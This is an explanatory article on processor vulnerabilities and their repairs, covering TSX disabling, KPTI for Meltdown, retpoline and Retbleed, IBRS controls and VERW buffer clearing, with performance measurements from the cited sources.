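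Firmware could set such bits instead, but many computers never receive new firmware. Petkov, who helps maintain Linux's code for x86 processors, discussed this problem in response to Das (2025). *x86/cpu/amd* corrects the workaround for another AMD erratum, and a colleague suggested that firmware updates probably included that workaround already. Petkov replied that data on how many people install such updates "paints an abysmal picture" and that Linux should never rely on firmware.

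### Turning off Intel's TSX

Disabling a feature can also withdraw something the maker advertised. Intel promoted its Haswell processors partly on Transactional Synchronization Extensions (TSX), which can speed up programs whose threads share data. Normally a thread locks the data so no other thread can interfere. With TSX, the program marks a group of instructions as a transaction and runs it without the lock. If another core interferes, the processor cancels the transaction, and the program redoes the work with the lock.

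In August 2014, *Intel Disables TSX Instructions* (Cutress, 2014) reported that Intel was turning off the TSX instructions in Haswell and some early Broadwell processors. According to Intel's erratum, quoted in *Intel about to disable TSX instructions?*, software using TSX could cause unpredictable system behaviour under complex timing conditions. Intel disabled the instructions with a microcode update. TechPowerUp's *Intel Haswell TSX Erratum as Grave as AMD Barcelona TLB Erratum* (2014) noted that TSX was still too new for any major software vendor to have adopted it, so few users would have noticed a slowdown.

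TSX caused further trouble on later processors. In October 2018, a microcode update for a memory-ordering problem disabled one of its two interfaces and restricted the other, Restricted Transactional Memory (RTM), according to Intel's *Performance Monitoring Impact of TSX Memory Ordering Issue*. A later update made the processor cancel every RTM transaction by default. Programs could keep running because they already needed a fallback for failed transactions. But by default the processor still reported RTM as available, so a program could keep starting transactions that would never succeed. Intel added a bit that updated software can check to see whether RTM transactions will always be cancelled, and a way for the operating system to hide the feature.

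Intel also added a control register for TSX, IA32_TSX_CTRL, as part of its response to a data leak called TSX Asynchronous Abort. Setting bit 0 cancels each RTM transaction before any instruction inside it can execute, even speculatively. Setting bit 1 hides RTM from programs that check which features the processor has. Intel says some processors need a microcode update to get this register. A manufacturer can therefore sometimes add a switch after selling a processor, but only for something that microcode can already control.

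Turning off a feature is more disruptive when programs have no alternative. Linux developers responded to a fault in RDSEED, an instruction that supplies random numbers, by making AMD's Zen 5 processors report that they lacked it. CachyOS, a version of Linux, had built its software specifically for Zen 5, on the assumption that RDSEED would be available. A participant in the discussion of the change, *x86/CPU/AMD*, reported that several CachyOS users could no longer reach their graphical desktop.

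### The Barcelona TLB bug and the EPYC Rome hang

TechPowerUp compared the 2014 TSX bug with one in Barcelona, AMD's 2007 quad-core server design. Barcelona's bug involved the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), a small memory that stores recent translations from a program's addresses to physical ones. The two bugs may have been equally serious, but the TSX workaround affected few programs because hardly any software used TSX in 2014. AMD's firmware workaround for Barcelona slowed ordinary programs, since almost every program depends on the TLB whenever it reads or writes memory. AMD later corrected the circuits in a new stepping.

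At the other extreme, most owners will never encounter the EPYC 7002 "Rome" hang. It appears after about 1,044 days without a reset, and Tom's Hardware's *AMD's EPYC Rome Chips Crash After 1,044 Days of Uptime* points out that most servers restart for maintenance long before then. The exceptions are servers that install updates without rebooting or that run critical services for years at a time.

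AMD said the exact time depends on the chip's clock settings. A Reddit user quoted by Tom's Hardware suggested the limit is about 1,042.5 days. At 2.8 billion ticks a second, the processor's cycle counter would by then reach 380000000000000 in hexadecimal, a round number that may not be a coincidence. AMD has not confirmed this explanation.

Turning off the CC6 sleep state, one of AMD's two suggested workarounds, takes very little code. Xen has a function that does it by clearing three bits in a model-specific register (MSR). Idle cores then use more power because they can no longer enter their deeper sleep. Rebooting every 1,000 days would also prevent the fault, without the extra power use.

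## How KPTI stopped Meltdown in the operating system

Operating system developers fixed Meltdown on processors already in use by changing how their systems arrange memory, so that the forbidden data was out of reach while an attacker's program ran. This fix used neither microcode nor a disable bit. Linux's version is called kernel page-table isolation, or KPTI.

### A permission check that comes too late

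The kernel is the core of an operating system. It runs with full privileges and handles every program's data, so the processor should stop ordinary programs from reading the kernel's memory. A chip vulnerable to Meltdown rejects such a read only after transient instructions have used the value and left a trace in the cache. Lipp and colleagues' attack works like the one-bit example in the MIT notes, but its array has 256 blocks instead of two, one for each possible value of a byte. The number of the fast block gives a whole secret byte.

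The attack must use the secret data before the fault takes effect, so its speed depends on where the data is stored. Lipp and colleagues read an average of 552 kilobytes a second from an Intel Core i7-8700K, with 0.009% errors, when the data was in the nearest cache. When it was only in main memory, most machines leaked less than 10 bytes a second, until the researchers raised the rate to 3.2 kilobytes a second. In one demonstration, they recovered passwords saved in the Firefox browser.

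### Page tables

Programs use virtual addresses, which the processor translates into physical memory addresses with a map called a page table. The operating system maintains this map, which divides memory into pages, usually of 4,096 bytes. On the Intel chips of the time, the map had four levels. The top table had 512 entries that each covered 512 gigabytes, and each table below it divided its range into 512 smaller ones, down to single pages. A control register called CR3 holds the address of the top table, so the kernel can switch to a different map by writing a new address to CR3.

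Each entry also has permission bits, one of which determines whether ordinary programs may use the page. Before KPTI, Linux put the kernel's memory in every program's map and relied on this bit to protect it. *KAISER* (2017), an article on the Linux news site LWN, explains that Linux did this for speed. A program enters the kernel whenever it makes a system call, a request for a service such as reading a file. With a shared map, the processor could enter the kernel without emptying the TLB, its small store of recent translations.

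The kernel's part of the map usually included all of physical memory, because the kernel may need to reach any of it. An ordinary program's map therefore had a translation for almost every byte in the computer, including other programs' secrets. Only the permission bit stopped the program from accessing this memory, and Meltdown bypassed that check.

### Why microcode was the wrong place for the repair

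The attack starts with an ordinary load, a simple instruction that doesn't use the microcode sequencer, so a match register has no microcode address to intercept. Fixed circuits translate the address, fetch the data and check the permission. Lipp and colleagues describe the flaw as a race between the fetch and the check. Making every fetch wait for its check would prevent the attack, but they expected this to slow every memory access significantly. Turning off out-of-order execution, the processor's ability to work ahead on later instructions, would also prevent it, but the loss of speed would be "devastating".

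Much of this explanation is inference, because Intel doesn't publish the design of these circuits. Intel said publicly in 2018 that a susceptible chip could still be working within its specification, but that doesn't show whether microcode could have helped. Before the details were public, The Register's *'Kernel memory leaking' Intel processor design flaw forces Linux, Windows redesign* (2018) reported that a microcode update apparently couldn't fix the flaw, but Intel was not available for comment. Lipp and colleagues wrote that year that no documentation settled the question, but in their 2020 article they wrote that fixing the vulnerability requires replacing the hardware. That seems right, given that every major operating system adopted a software fix that slowed computers and Intel then changed its later chips.

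### Two maps for each program

KPTI gives each program two maps. The kernel map covers everything, as before. The user map covers the program's own memory and the small part of the kernel that the processor needs on the way in and out. Linux kernel documentation's *Page Table Isolation (PTI)* describes how the system switches between them:

1. While the program runs, CR3 points to the user map.
2. The program makes a system call, causes a fault, or receives an interrupt from a device. The processor enters privileged mode and starts the kernel's entry code, which is in both maps.
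3. The entry code writes the address of the kernel map to CR3.
4. The kernel does its work with all of its memory available.
5. The exit code writes the address of the user map to CR3.
6. The processor leaves privileged mode and resumes the program.

The two top tables are next to each other in memory, so the entry code can get from one to the other by changing a single bit of the address. Only the top level needs a second copy of the entries for the program's memory, because both maps share the levels below.

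Linux also guards against a mistake in step 5 by marking the program's memory as non-executable in the kernel map. If a bug makes the kernel return to the program without switching maps, the program crashes at its first instruction instead of running with the kernel exposed.

When a program attempts Meltdown with KPTI on, it tries to read a byte at a kernel address, and the processor looks for a translation. The user map has none, so the processor has no physical address to fetch from, and the later instructions never receive the secret. The chip still checks permissions too late and still executes later instructions after a forbidden read, but KPTI works because it doesn't depend on that check.

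Old translations in the TLB could defeat KPTI. Operating systems used to mark kernel pages as "global", which kept their translations in the TLB when the processor switched maps. Gruss, Hansen and Gregg (2018) warn in *Kernel Isolation* that leaving the mark in place would completely undermine the protection. Linux therefore removed the mark from all kernel pages that are not in both maps.

When Lipp and colleagues attacked a Linux system with KAISER, the research prototype of KPTI, they found no leak of kernel or physical memory. Meltdown can still read the few kilobytes of the kernel that must stay in the user map. These hold no passwords or keys but may hold addresses that show where the rest of the kernel is. KPTI also does not protect against Spectre branch target injection or later attacks on the processor's internal buffers. Compiler developers created retpoline to counter branch target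 injection, while the later attacks require clearing the buffers.

### From KAISER to KPTI

Researchers at Graz University of Technology built KAISER before anyone had published Meltdown, to stop a less serious leak. Linux can load its kernel at a different random address each time it starts, a defence called KASLR (kernel address-space layout randomisation). An attacker who has found a bug in the kernel then doesn't know which address to target. But a program could find the kernel's address by timing the processor's response to forbidden reads.

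Gruss, Lipp and colleagues measured one such attack, which reads the same forbidden address twice, in *KASLR is Dead*. The second fault took 12,282 cycles if the address was in the map and 12,307 if it was not. With KAISER, both cases took 14,621 cycles because neither address was in the user map.

Gruss (2017), in *x86_64*, offered the prototype code to Linux developers on 4 May. Dave Hansen, a Linux developer at Intel, rewrote much of it and posted the new version on 31 October in *KAISER* (Hansen, 2017), presenting it as a defence for KASLR. One reader of the LWN article couldn't see why hiding kernel addresses had suddenly become worth so much processor time.

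Meltdown, published in January 2018, was a much better reason to use KAISER. Developers of Linux, Windows and macOS had prepared versions of it while the flaw was still secret. Microsoft called its version KVA Shadow, and Apple called its version Double Map.

The KAISER prototype needed a lot of work before people could rely on it. It left each program's kernel stack, a working area that may contain secrets, in the user map. KPTI replaced those stacks in the user map with small entry stacks that the kernel uses only briefly. Interrupts that the kernel can't postpone were also difficult. One might arrive after the exit code had switched to the user map but before the processor had left the kernel, so the interrupt code needed another way to tell which map to restore. On Windows, some drivers and antivirus programs assumed a shared map, which caused compatibility problems until updates fixed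 them.

### How process-context identifiers reduce the cost

Writing to CR3 adds some time to each switch. On a processor without process-context identifiers (PCIDs), the write also empties the TLB, so the processor must look up the translations again in the page tables.

A PCID is a tag on each TLB entry that identifies the map it came from. The processor uses an entry only if its tag matches the current map, so translations from both maps can stay in the TLB together. A program still can't use the kernel's translations, because their tag is different. According to Hansen, Linux could use PCIDs on Intel's Haswell and newer chips.

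Hansen tested this with lseek, a very quick system call. A single thread made 5.2 million calls a second without KAISER, 3.0 million with KAISER and PCIDs, and 2.2 million with KAISER alone. KAISER therefore added about 140 nanoseconds to each call with PCIDs and about 260 without them.

What this means for a whole program depends mostly on how often it enters the kernel. Assume that a program makes 100,000 system calls a second on one 3 GHz core, that each call needs two map switches, and that each switch takes 200 cycles:

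100,000 × 2 × 200 = 40 million cycles a second

40 million ÷ 3 billion ≈ 1.3% of the core's time

The assumption of 200 cycles per switch is realistic, since at 3 GHz Hansen's 140 nanoseconds would be about 420 cycles per call, or 210 per switch. But the calculation leaves out the time the program later loses to extra TLB misses, which can be longer than the time the switches take.

### Measurements from 0.28% to over 800%

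Gruss, Lipp and colleagues reported that KAISER slowed an Intel Core i7-6700K, a Skylake processor, by an average of 0.28% across three sets of benchmarks. Two of these, PARSEC and SPLASH-2x, consist mainly of heavy computation, and the third, pgbench, tests a database. No test slowed by more than 0.68%.

Hansen rejected that figure. Most of the workloads his team ran had single-digit slowdowns, typically 5%, but a networking test that made a great many system calls slowed by about 30%. In *x86_64* (2017), a message to the Linux kernel mailing list, an early tester reported that building a kernel inside a virtual machine took about 10% longer on a Xeon E3-1240 V2. Gruss found this plausible because virtual machines add overhead and the chip was an older design.

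Part of the disagreement may come from the TLB. The KAISER researchers believed that recent Intel chips avoided emptying it at each switch, even though their prototype didn't use PCIDs. But Linux's documentation states that without PCIDs, every write to CR3 empties the whole TLB. The choice of benchmarks probably mattered too, because a program that spends nearly all its time computing rarely switches maps.

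Brendan Gregg, a performance engineer at Netflix, made the comparison easier by varying the rate of system calls. *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions* (Gregg, 2018) describes his test program, which alternates between a fast system call and ordinary work on up to 100 megabytes of memory. The table combines results from that post and from the later article he wrote with Gruss and Hansen.

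| Workload | PCIDs | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Test program, few system calls | No | Near 0% |
| Test program, 50,000 calls a second per CPU | No | 2.6% |
| Test program, 50,000 calls a second per CPU | Yes | 1.1% |
| Test program, over 10 million calls a second per CPU | No | Over 800% |
| MySQL database, 75,000 calls a second on each of 8 CPUs | Not stated | 5% |
| Application under a stress test, 210,000 calls a second per CPU | Not stated | 25% |

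The 800% result is from a program that does almost nothing except enter and leave the kernel. Real programs are unlikely to come close to it. Netflix's busiest services were databases, which made around 50,000 calls a second per CPU. At that rate, the calculation above gives about 0.7%, somewhat below the 1.1% measured with PCIDs and far below the 2.6% measured without them.

The call rate predicts the slowdown imperfectly. From the test program's results, Gregg predicted a slowdown of less than 12% for the application in the last row. The measured slowdown was 25%, and Gregg traced the loss to the time the processor spent looking up translations after TLB misses.

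Administrators can recover some of the lost speed by using larger pages, so that a program needs fewer address translations. At 5,000 calls a second, Gregg's test program ran 0.5% slower with KPTI and PCIDs, but 3% faster once it also used large pages. That gain came from the large pages, which would probably have helped an unprotected computer too. Gregg expected KPTI to slow Netflix's systems by between 0.1% and 6%, and by less than 2% after tuning. The Register's early estimate of a 5 to 30% slowdown was too high for workloads like these.

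### Processors that do not need KPTI

Intel's ninth-generation Core processors have hardware protection against Meltdown, according to Lipp and colleagues. MIT's *Frequently Asked Questions for Lipp et al.'s "Meltdown"* also describes recent Intel processors as not vulnerable. Intel hasn't published the details of the change, but MIT suggests that the processor might check the permission while it reads the cache and, if the check fails, pass a zero to the later instructions in place of the secret.

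AMD's processors never needed KPTI for Meltdown. AMD told Linux developers that its design blocks even speculative access to privileged data when that access would cause a fault. Gruss, Hansen and Gregg give a slightly different account, in which AMD's chips also check late but don't let later instructions use the forbidden data. Most Arm designs were safe too, with exceptions such as the Cortex-A75 and some of Apple's and Samsung's own cores.

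By default, Linux checks the processor model at startup and uses KPTI only where needed. An administrator can also turn it off on a vulnerable machine, for instance one that runs only trusted programs, to regain the lost speed.

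## How retpoline avoids a flawed branch predictor

KPTI hides the kernel's memory while an attacker's program runs, but Spectre branch target injection makes the kernel itself read the secret. KPTI's second memory map does not help, because the kernel's own map includes all of memory. The fix has to stop the processor from speculatively running code the attacker chooses.

Paul Turner, an engineer at Google, found a way to do this in software and called it retpoline, from "return" and "trampoline". He presented it to Linux developers on 4 January 2018 (Turner (2018), in *[RFC] Retpoline*). A compiler replaces each vulnerable branch with a short sequence of instructions that reaches the same destination without using the predictor the attacker can train.

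### How an attacker steers an indirect branch

A direct branch has its destination written into the instruction. An indirect branch takes its destination from a register or memory, so the same instruction can lead to different places. Intel gives the example of a sorting function that receives a comparison function from its caller. Because the address of the comparison function isn't known in advance, the sorting code calls it indirectly. Kernels have traditionally handled system calls in a similar way, looking up the requested service in a table of addresses and calling the address they find, as Oracle describes in a guide to Spectre defences.

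The processor records where earlier indirect branches went in a table called the branch target buffer, then uses the recorded address to guess a branch's destination and continue speculatively from there. Intel (2018) explains that on some processors, only part of a branch's address determines which entry it uses, so two branches in different programs can share an entry.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a predictor uses only the last three hexadecimal digits of a branch's address, and that the kernel has an indirect branch at an address ending in A40. The attacker's program repeatedly runs its own indirect branch, at another address ending in A40, to a destination the attacker chose. The program then makes a system call. When the kernel reaches its branch, the processor finds the attacker's destination in the table and speculatively runs the code there.

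That code must already be in the kernel's memory map. The attacker therefore looks for a "gadget", a few instructions that load a secret and then access memory at a location that depends on it. The access leaves a trace in the cache, as in Meltdown. An attacker who can only make the processor mispredict an "if" statement has fewer gadgets to choose from, because the processor can guess only between the two paths that follow the statement.

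Intel lists five things that an attack of this kind needs:

1. The victim has secret data that the attacker wants.
2. The attacker has some way to refer to the secret, such as an address passed to the kernel in a system call.
3. That reference is still available, for example in a register, when the victim reaches a vulnerable indirect branch.
4. The attacker makes the processor mispredict the branch and run a gadget that leaks the secret.
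5. The gadget runs before the processor discovers the wrong guess.

Retpoline removes only item 4, the attacker's control over the prediction. The secret, the reference and the gadget remain, but the attack fails because it requires all five items.

### Using the return predictor instead

Software can't make the processor take an indirect branch without predicting its target. According to Turner's fuller description for Google, retpoline instead uses an instruction whose predicted target the program can set.

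Retpoline uses the return instruction, which ends a function and goes back to the code that called it. When a program calls a function, the processor saves the return address on the stack, an area of the program's memory, and also in the return predictor, a small store inside the processor that Intel calls the return stack buffer. At the return, the processor takes the newest address from the predictor and continues there speculatively, then checks it against the copy in memory. If they differ, the program continues from the address in memory.

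A program can overwrite the copy of a return address in memory without changing the copy in the predictor. Retpoline uses this to send speculative execution somewhere harmless while the program goes to its real destination.

### One indirect jump, line by line

Take an indirect jump to the address in a register called rax. Intel's replacement has five lines:

| Line | Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|
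| 1 | `call` line 4 | Saves the address of line 2 as the return address and goes to line 4 |
| 2 | `pause; lfence` | Holds up speculation |
| 3 | `jmp` line 2 | Goes back to line 2 |
| 4 | `mov %rax, (%rsp)` | Overwrites the return address in memory with the real destination |
| 5 | `ret` | Returns to the address in memory |

The two copies of the return address change as follows:

| Moment | Top of the stack in memory | Top of the return predictor | Where the processor goes next |
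|---|---|---|---|
| Before line 1 | Earlier data | Earlier entry | Line 1 |
| After line 1 | Line 2 | Line 2 | Line 4 |
| After line 4 | Real destination | Line 2 | Line 5 |
| During line 5, on a guess | Real destination | Earlier entry | Lines 2 and 3, speculatively |
| After line 5 | Earlier data | Earlier entry | Real destination |

The call in line 1 is direct, so there is no indirect prediction for the attacker to influence. The call puts the address of line 2 both on the stack in memory and in the processor's return stack buffer. Line 4 then changes only the copy in memory.

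At line 5, the processor uses the return predictor to predict the destination and starts running line 2 speculatively. Lines 2 and 3 form an endless loop that accesses no secret data, so this speculation can't leak any. When the processor checks its prediction against the address in memory, it discards the loop's work and jumps to the real destination. LFENCE is normally a slow instruction, but it adds little delay here because lines 2 and 3 only ever run speculatively.

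The trap can take other forms. Turner's original loop had no LFENCE. Linux now uses a single INT3 instruction, which is meant for debuggers but also stops speculation.

Replacing an indirect call takes one more step, because the function must be able to return afterwards. The compiler adds an outer call that saves the correct return address in both places, then uses the five lines to reach the function. The processor can predict the function's own return correctly because nothing has altered that address.

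### Rebuilding the software

Compilers generate most indirect branches, so a developer can apply retpoline by rebuilding the program with a compiler that supports it. Compilers don't rewrite hand-written assembly, so someone has to find and replace the indirect branches there. A Linux kernel built with an older compiler has retpolines only in its hand-written assembly, and it reports that it is still vulnerable.

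Retpoline doesn't protect programs that nobody can rebuild, for example because their source code is lost. A microcode update applies to those programs too, but Intel's updates for branch target injection mostly added controls, such as those in IA32_SPEC_CTRL, that the operating system has to use.

Turner did not think most programs needed retpoline. An attacker has to know the victim's code and memory layout in detail, which is hard for an obscure application and much easier for an operating system that millions of people run. The kernel was also the easiest large program to rebuild, since its developers control the source and already distribute updates.

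Linux keeps shared copies of the five lines, one for each register that might hold a destination, and the compiler makes each indirect branch go through the right copy. This keeps the program smaller than inserting all five lines at every branch would. At start-up the kernel checks the processor and replaces the retpolines with ordinary indirect branches if the chip has adequate hardware protection. One kernel file can therefore work on both old and new processors.

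Most applications have no such mechanism. Fogh (2018) argued in *In debt to Retpoline* that adding retpoline to general-purpose compilers would create lasting technical debt for this reason. A company like Google can keep track of its software and rebuild it for each new chip. Elsewhere, old programs and virtual machines run for years without support, and their retpolines would become slow or unsafe if a later processor predicted returns differently. Processor designers might then feel unable to improve return prediction.

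Fogh also foresaw a conflict with hardware that checks a program's control flow. Intel later added a shadow stack, which keeps a protected second copy of each return address and raises an error if the original has changed. Retpoline changes the original every time it runs, so a program can't use both.

### What retpoline cost in 2018

On the Intel Xeon servers Google tested, retpoline raised the average time for an indirect branch from about 3 cycles to about 30. That is close to the time with prediction turned off, as expected, since the processor's prediction is always wrong with retpoline.

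The effect on a whole program depends on how often it runs indirect branches. At a million a second, the extra 27 cycles each would take up 0.9% of a 3 GHz core's time. Turner reported a total slowdown of 0 to 1.5% on Google's workloads, including some that process network packets at high rates. The kernel has fewer indirect branches than a typical C++ program, and Google had also optimized the busiest ones. If a branch nearly always goes to the same function, the program can compare the target address with that function's address and take a direct branch when they match.

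Fogh measured a larger penalty of about 50 cycles on an Intel Core i7-6700K, in a test designed to be unfavourable to retpoline. The test took 350 cycles with a plain indirect jump and 402 to 411 with different versions of retpoline. In another test, where the instructions after the branch had to wait for earlier results anyway, retpoline was as fast as the plain jump.

The main alternative to retpoline was Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation (IBRS), a control Intel added through microcode to stop ordinary programs from influencing the kernel's predictions. At first the kernel had to switch it on at every entry. T-Systems, an IT services company, tested the January 2018 kernels of two Linux distributions and found that IBRS added over 600 nanoseconds to each system call, about four times what KPTI added.

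At 3 GHz, 600 nanoseconds is 1,800 cycles, about the time 67 retpolines take at Turner's figure. The two measurements come from different machines, but a short system call is unlikely to contain close to 67 indirect branches. Google therefore had a strong case for retpoline's speed, and Intel agreed that it could outperform the hardware controls for some workloads.

### When the return predictor runs empty

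Retpoline is safe only if the processor uses its return predictor to predict returns. To make this more reliable, Intel advised installing new microcode on Core processors from the Broadwell generation onwards, but did not explain in detail what the microcode changed.

When the return predictor is empty, Skylake chips and their close relatives can predict a return from the branch target buffer, the table that retpoline is meant to avoid. The microcode did not remove this problem.

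Deep chains of function calls can empty the predictor. Suppose it holds 16 addresses and a program makes 20 nested calls. The last four calls push out the four oldest addresses. As the functions finish, the first 16 returns use up the remaining addresses, so the predictor is empty for the last four. Retpoline makes this slightly more likely, as Fogh noted, because the call in line 1 takes up an entry and may push out an old one.

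Several other events can empty the predictor, including a switch between programs, a deep sleep state and the loading of a microcode update. If an interrupt arrives between lines 1 and 5 of a retpoline, the interrupt code may use up the entry that line 5 needs. Ordinary returns are exposed too, and the kernel has far more of them than retpolines.

The usual defence is to refill the predictor, which engineers call "RSB stuffing". Intel's version makes 16 calls in a row, each of which leaves the address of a harmless trap in the predictor. The calls also put 16 unwanted 8-byte addresses on the stack in memory, so the code moves the stack pointer by 128 bytes to drop them, which leaves the predictor's 16 safe entries in place. According to Turner, a full refill takes 30 to 45 cycles.

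Linux refills the predictor when it switches between programs and, on many processors, when control returns from a virtual machine to the hypervisor. A long enough run of returns can still empty it (Linux kernel documentation's *RSB-related mitigations*). Refilling before every return would be safer but would slow one of the most common instructions in any program. Linux kernel documentation's *Spectre Side Channels* therefore describes retpoline on Skylake-era systems as covering "most, but not all" cases.

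### Retbleed

Intel had described attacks through deep call chains as theoretically possible but low risk. In July 2022, Wikner and Razavi of ETH Zurich demonstrated one in *RETBLEED*. They read kernel memory on fully patched Intel and AMD systems by attacking return instructions, which retpoline used on the assumption that they were safe.

On Intel chips, the Retbleed attack used system calls whose functions were nested deeply enough to empty the return predictor. *Retbleed*, the project's web page, reports more than a thousand places in Linux where a system call could create these conditions.

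AMD's chips were easier to attack because the return predictor did not need to be empty. The attacker runs an indirect jump whose address shares a predictor entry with a return in the kernel. The processor records an indirect jump in that entry. When the kernel reaches the return, the processor uses the branch target buffer and goes to the attacker's destination. Line 5 of a retpoline is a return, so the attack also works on retpoline itself.

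The attacker also has to put a kernel address into the branch target buffer, although an ordinary program can't run code in the kernel. Wikner and Razavi found that the program can do this by trying to jump to a kernel address. The jump causes a fault, but the predictor still records the destination.

The attack leaked 219 bytes a second on an Intel Coffee Lake chip, or a megabyte in about 76 minutes, and 3.9 kilobytes a second on an AMD Zen 2, or a megabyte in a little over four minutes. The researchers confirmed the flaw on AMD's Zen 1, Zen 1+ and Zen 2 and on Intel's sixth to eighth Core generations. AMD launched Zen 2 after Spectre became public.

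Linux developers changed 68 files in response, adding 1,783 lines and removing 387. On the affected Intel chips, Linux switched to IBRS, the control that retpoline had helped it avoid. On AMD chips, developers replaced every return in the kernel with a jump to one shared return. A short routine runs on each entry to the kernel and clears whatever the predictor has recorded for that return, including anything an attacker trained it to predict.

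The researchers measured 14% overhead with the AMD patches and 39% with the Intel ones. These figures aren't directly comparable with Google's 0 to 1.5% because the workloads differed. Still, part of retpoline's speed advantage on Skylake came from leaving a security gap open, and closing it slowed the processors considerably.

Linux later added call depth tracking, a lower-overhead option for Intel chips that Intel (2022) also lists. With this option, the kernel keeps retpoline, counts its own calls and returns, and refills the return predictor when it is nearly empty.

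Windows's exposure is less clear. The researchers tested only Linux but warned that Windows and Apple computers with the same chips had the same hardware flaw. Intel replied that Windows was not affected because it already used IBRS by default. Both claims can be true, since IBRS blocks the attack without correcting the chip. However, Intel's statement is good evidence only for Intel processors.

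A few months earlier, in March 2022, AMD had advised against another software defence, a faster alternative to retpoline that it had previously promoted. This defence put an LFENCE before the indirect branch so that the destination would be ready when the processor reached the branch. Fogh had suggested the same thing in 2018 as a less secure way to avoid retpoline's long-term technical debt. AMD advised against it because the processor might still speculate for long enough to leak data, and recommended retpoline or IBRS instead.

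### Where retpoline is still in use

Intel now recommends enhanced IBRS, a version that the operating system can leave switched on, for every processor that has it. AMD's equivalent is Automatic IBRS. Linux kernel documentation calls enhanced IBRS more efficient than retpoline, so the speed argument of 2018 no longer applies to newer chips. Oracle lists the defaults in Linux 6.13:

| Processor | Default defence for the kernel |
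|---|---|
| Intel with enhanced IBRS | Enhanced IBRS |
| Intel without it, affected by Retbleed | Basic IBRS |
| Other vulnerable Intel chips | Retpoline |
| AMD with Automatic IBRS | Automatic IBRS |
| Other vulnerable AMD chips | Retpoline, with the shared return where Retbleed applies |

Retpoline is still useful as an extra defence on some newer chips. In branch history injection, an attacker can't insert a destination into the kernel's part of the predictor, but can run a particular series of branches to influence which existing entry the processor picks. Retpoline blocks this because it doesn't use those entries. Intel's guidance, updated in April 2024, lists it as an option for use alongside enhanced IBRS. If the processor has a control bit that stops returns from using other predictors when the return predictor is empty, software should set that too. For recent chips, Intel suggests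 considering other controls first because they work with the shadow stack.

Linux also uses the branches that compilers had already redirected for retpoline to work around another flaw, Indirect Target Selection. This flaw exists in some Intel chips with enhanced IBRS and affects only branches that end in the lower half of a 64-byte cache line. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Indirect Target Selection (ITS)*, the kernel goes through its retpoline sites at run time and redirects the vulnerable ones to new indirect branches in the upper half of a line.

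## What decides which layer can repair a flaw

Many processor repairs need both a microcode update and new software. The update adds a new command to the chip, and the operating system has to use that command at the right moment. For other flaws, one of the two is enough, and for some, neither helps.

### Commands that microcode added for branch prediction

With up-to-date microcode, all of Intel's supported processors have three controls for indirect branch prediction. Intel describes what each one does:

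- Indirect Branch Restricted Speculation (IBRS), the main alternative to retpoline, keeps less privileged software from controlling the predictions of more privileged software.
- Single Thread Indirect Branch Predictors (STIBP) keeps one thread from controlling the predictions of the other thread on the same core.
- The Indirect Branch Predictor Barrier (IBPB) is a single command, not a setting. Software that ran before it can't control the predictions of software that runs after it on the same thread.

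IBRS and STIBP are bits in IA32_SPEC_CTRL, and the operating system issues IBPB by writing to a second register. A microcode update can add these controls while a computer is running, so Intel tells software to check for them again after each update.

The operating system has to decide when to use the controls because it has information that the processor lacks. For branch prediction, the processor distinguishes four privilege levels: the kernel, ordinary programs, and the same two inside a virtual machine. It has no record of which user owns a program. When the operating system switches from one user's program to another's, the privilege level stays the same, so IBRS does not separate them. The operating system can issue IBPB at that point, or skip it when the two programs don't need protection from each other.

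On some processors, software using the original IBRS must write the bit again after every entry to the kernel, even if it is already 1. On some older Core processors, STIBP disables some of the predictors, which slows both threads, and Intel advises against leaving it on for all programs on those processors.

Enhanced IBRS, which can stay switched on, removes most of this work and makes STIBP unnecessary. But it doesn't separate two programs at the same privilege level, so the operating system still needs IBPB.

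### Clearing buffers with an obsolete instruction

Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS) is a group of flaws in Intel processors that researchers and Intel made public in 2019. Small buffers in these processors hold data on its way to or from memory, and the processor doesn't wipe an entry after using it. If a program's load then faults, the processor can briefly give it the old contents, which may have come from the kernel or another program. The attacker recovers this data through cache timing, as in Meltdown.

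Intel's repair uses VERW, an old instruction that checks whether a program may write to a given segment of memory. Modern software has almost no use for it. A microcode update gave VERW a side effect: it now also overwrites the leaky buffers. The Linux kernel's *Microarchitectural Data Sampling (MDS) mitigation* explains how the two halves work together:

1. The computer loads the microcode update, which also turns on a flag called MD_CLEAR.
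2. The kernel finds the flag and enables its own half of the repair.
3. A program makes a system call. The kernel does the work, and some of its data stays behind in the buffers.
4. The kernel restores the program's registers and then runs VERW, just before it leaves privileged mode.
5. The microcode overwrites the buffers.
6. The program resumes and finds nothing of the kernel's to sample.

The kernel waits until step 4 to run VERW because any data it touched afterwards would go back into the buffers. An interrupt that the kernel can't postpone might still arrive between steps 5 and 6. Linux leaves that gap open because such interrupts are rare, an ordinary program has no known way to time them, and an attack would need a great many.

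The repair needs both the new microcode and the new kernel. The microcode lets VERW clear the buffers, but an old kernel never runs it. If a new kernel runs VERW without the microcode, the instruction only does its original check and wastes a few cycles. In a virtual machine, the hypervisor may have the new microcode but not yet show the flag to its guests. A Linux guest then runs VERW anyway, in case this clears the buffers, and reports the protection as a best effort.

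Clearing the buffers on the way out of the kernel also doesn't stop one thread from sampling the data of another running on the same core, because the two share some of the buffers all the time. The store buffer, which holds data waiting to go to memory, is instead split in half between the threads while both are running. When one goes idle, the other gets the whole buffer, so on chips where only the store buffer leaks, Linux clears it with VERW before a thread goes idle. On other affected chips, Linux skips this step, which its documentation describes as "window dressing".

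Intel published benchmarks to show that the MDS mitigations reduce performance only slightly. PC Gamer's *Intel posts benchmarks showing performance impact of new CPU flaws* reported them but called the selection "cherry-picked", so they are weak evidence about programs that enter the kernel often.

Intel's SGX feature lets a program set up an enclave, a protected area that should be safe even from the operating system. According to Intel, some processors automatically overwrite the affected buffers whenever they enter or leave an enclave. An enclave couldn't depend on a repair that relied on the operating system, because the operating system might be the attacker.

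### The same method in 2024 and 2025

Once kernels had code to run VERW on every exit, processor makers could reuse that code for other flaws. In March 2024, Intel disclosed Register File Data Sampling, a flaw through which a program on one of its Atom or efficiency cores could recover values that the kernel had left in registers. Phoronix's *New Intel CPU Microcode & "RFDS" Linux Kernel Patch For New Security Vulnerabilities* describes the repair, which again combines a microcode update with running VERW before the kernel returns to the program.

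AMD adopted the method in July 2025 for Transient Scheduler Attacks (TSA), which affect its Zen 3 and Zen 4 designs. According to The Hacker News' *AMD Transient Scheduler Attacks* (2025), Microsoft and ETH Zurich researchers found the flaws in a study that stress-tested the isolation between programs.

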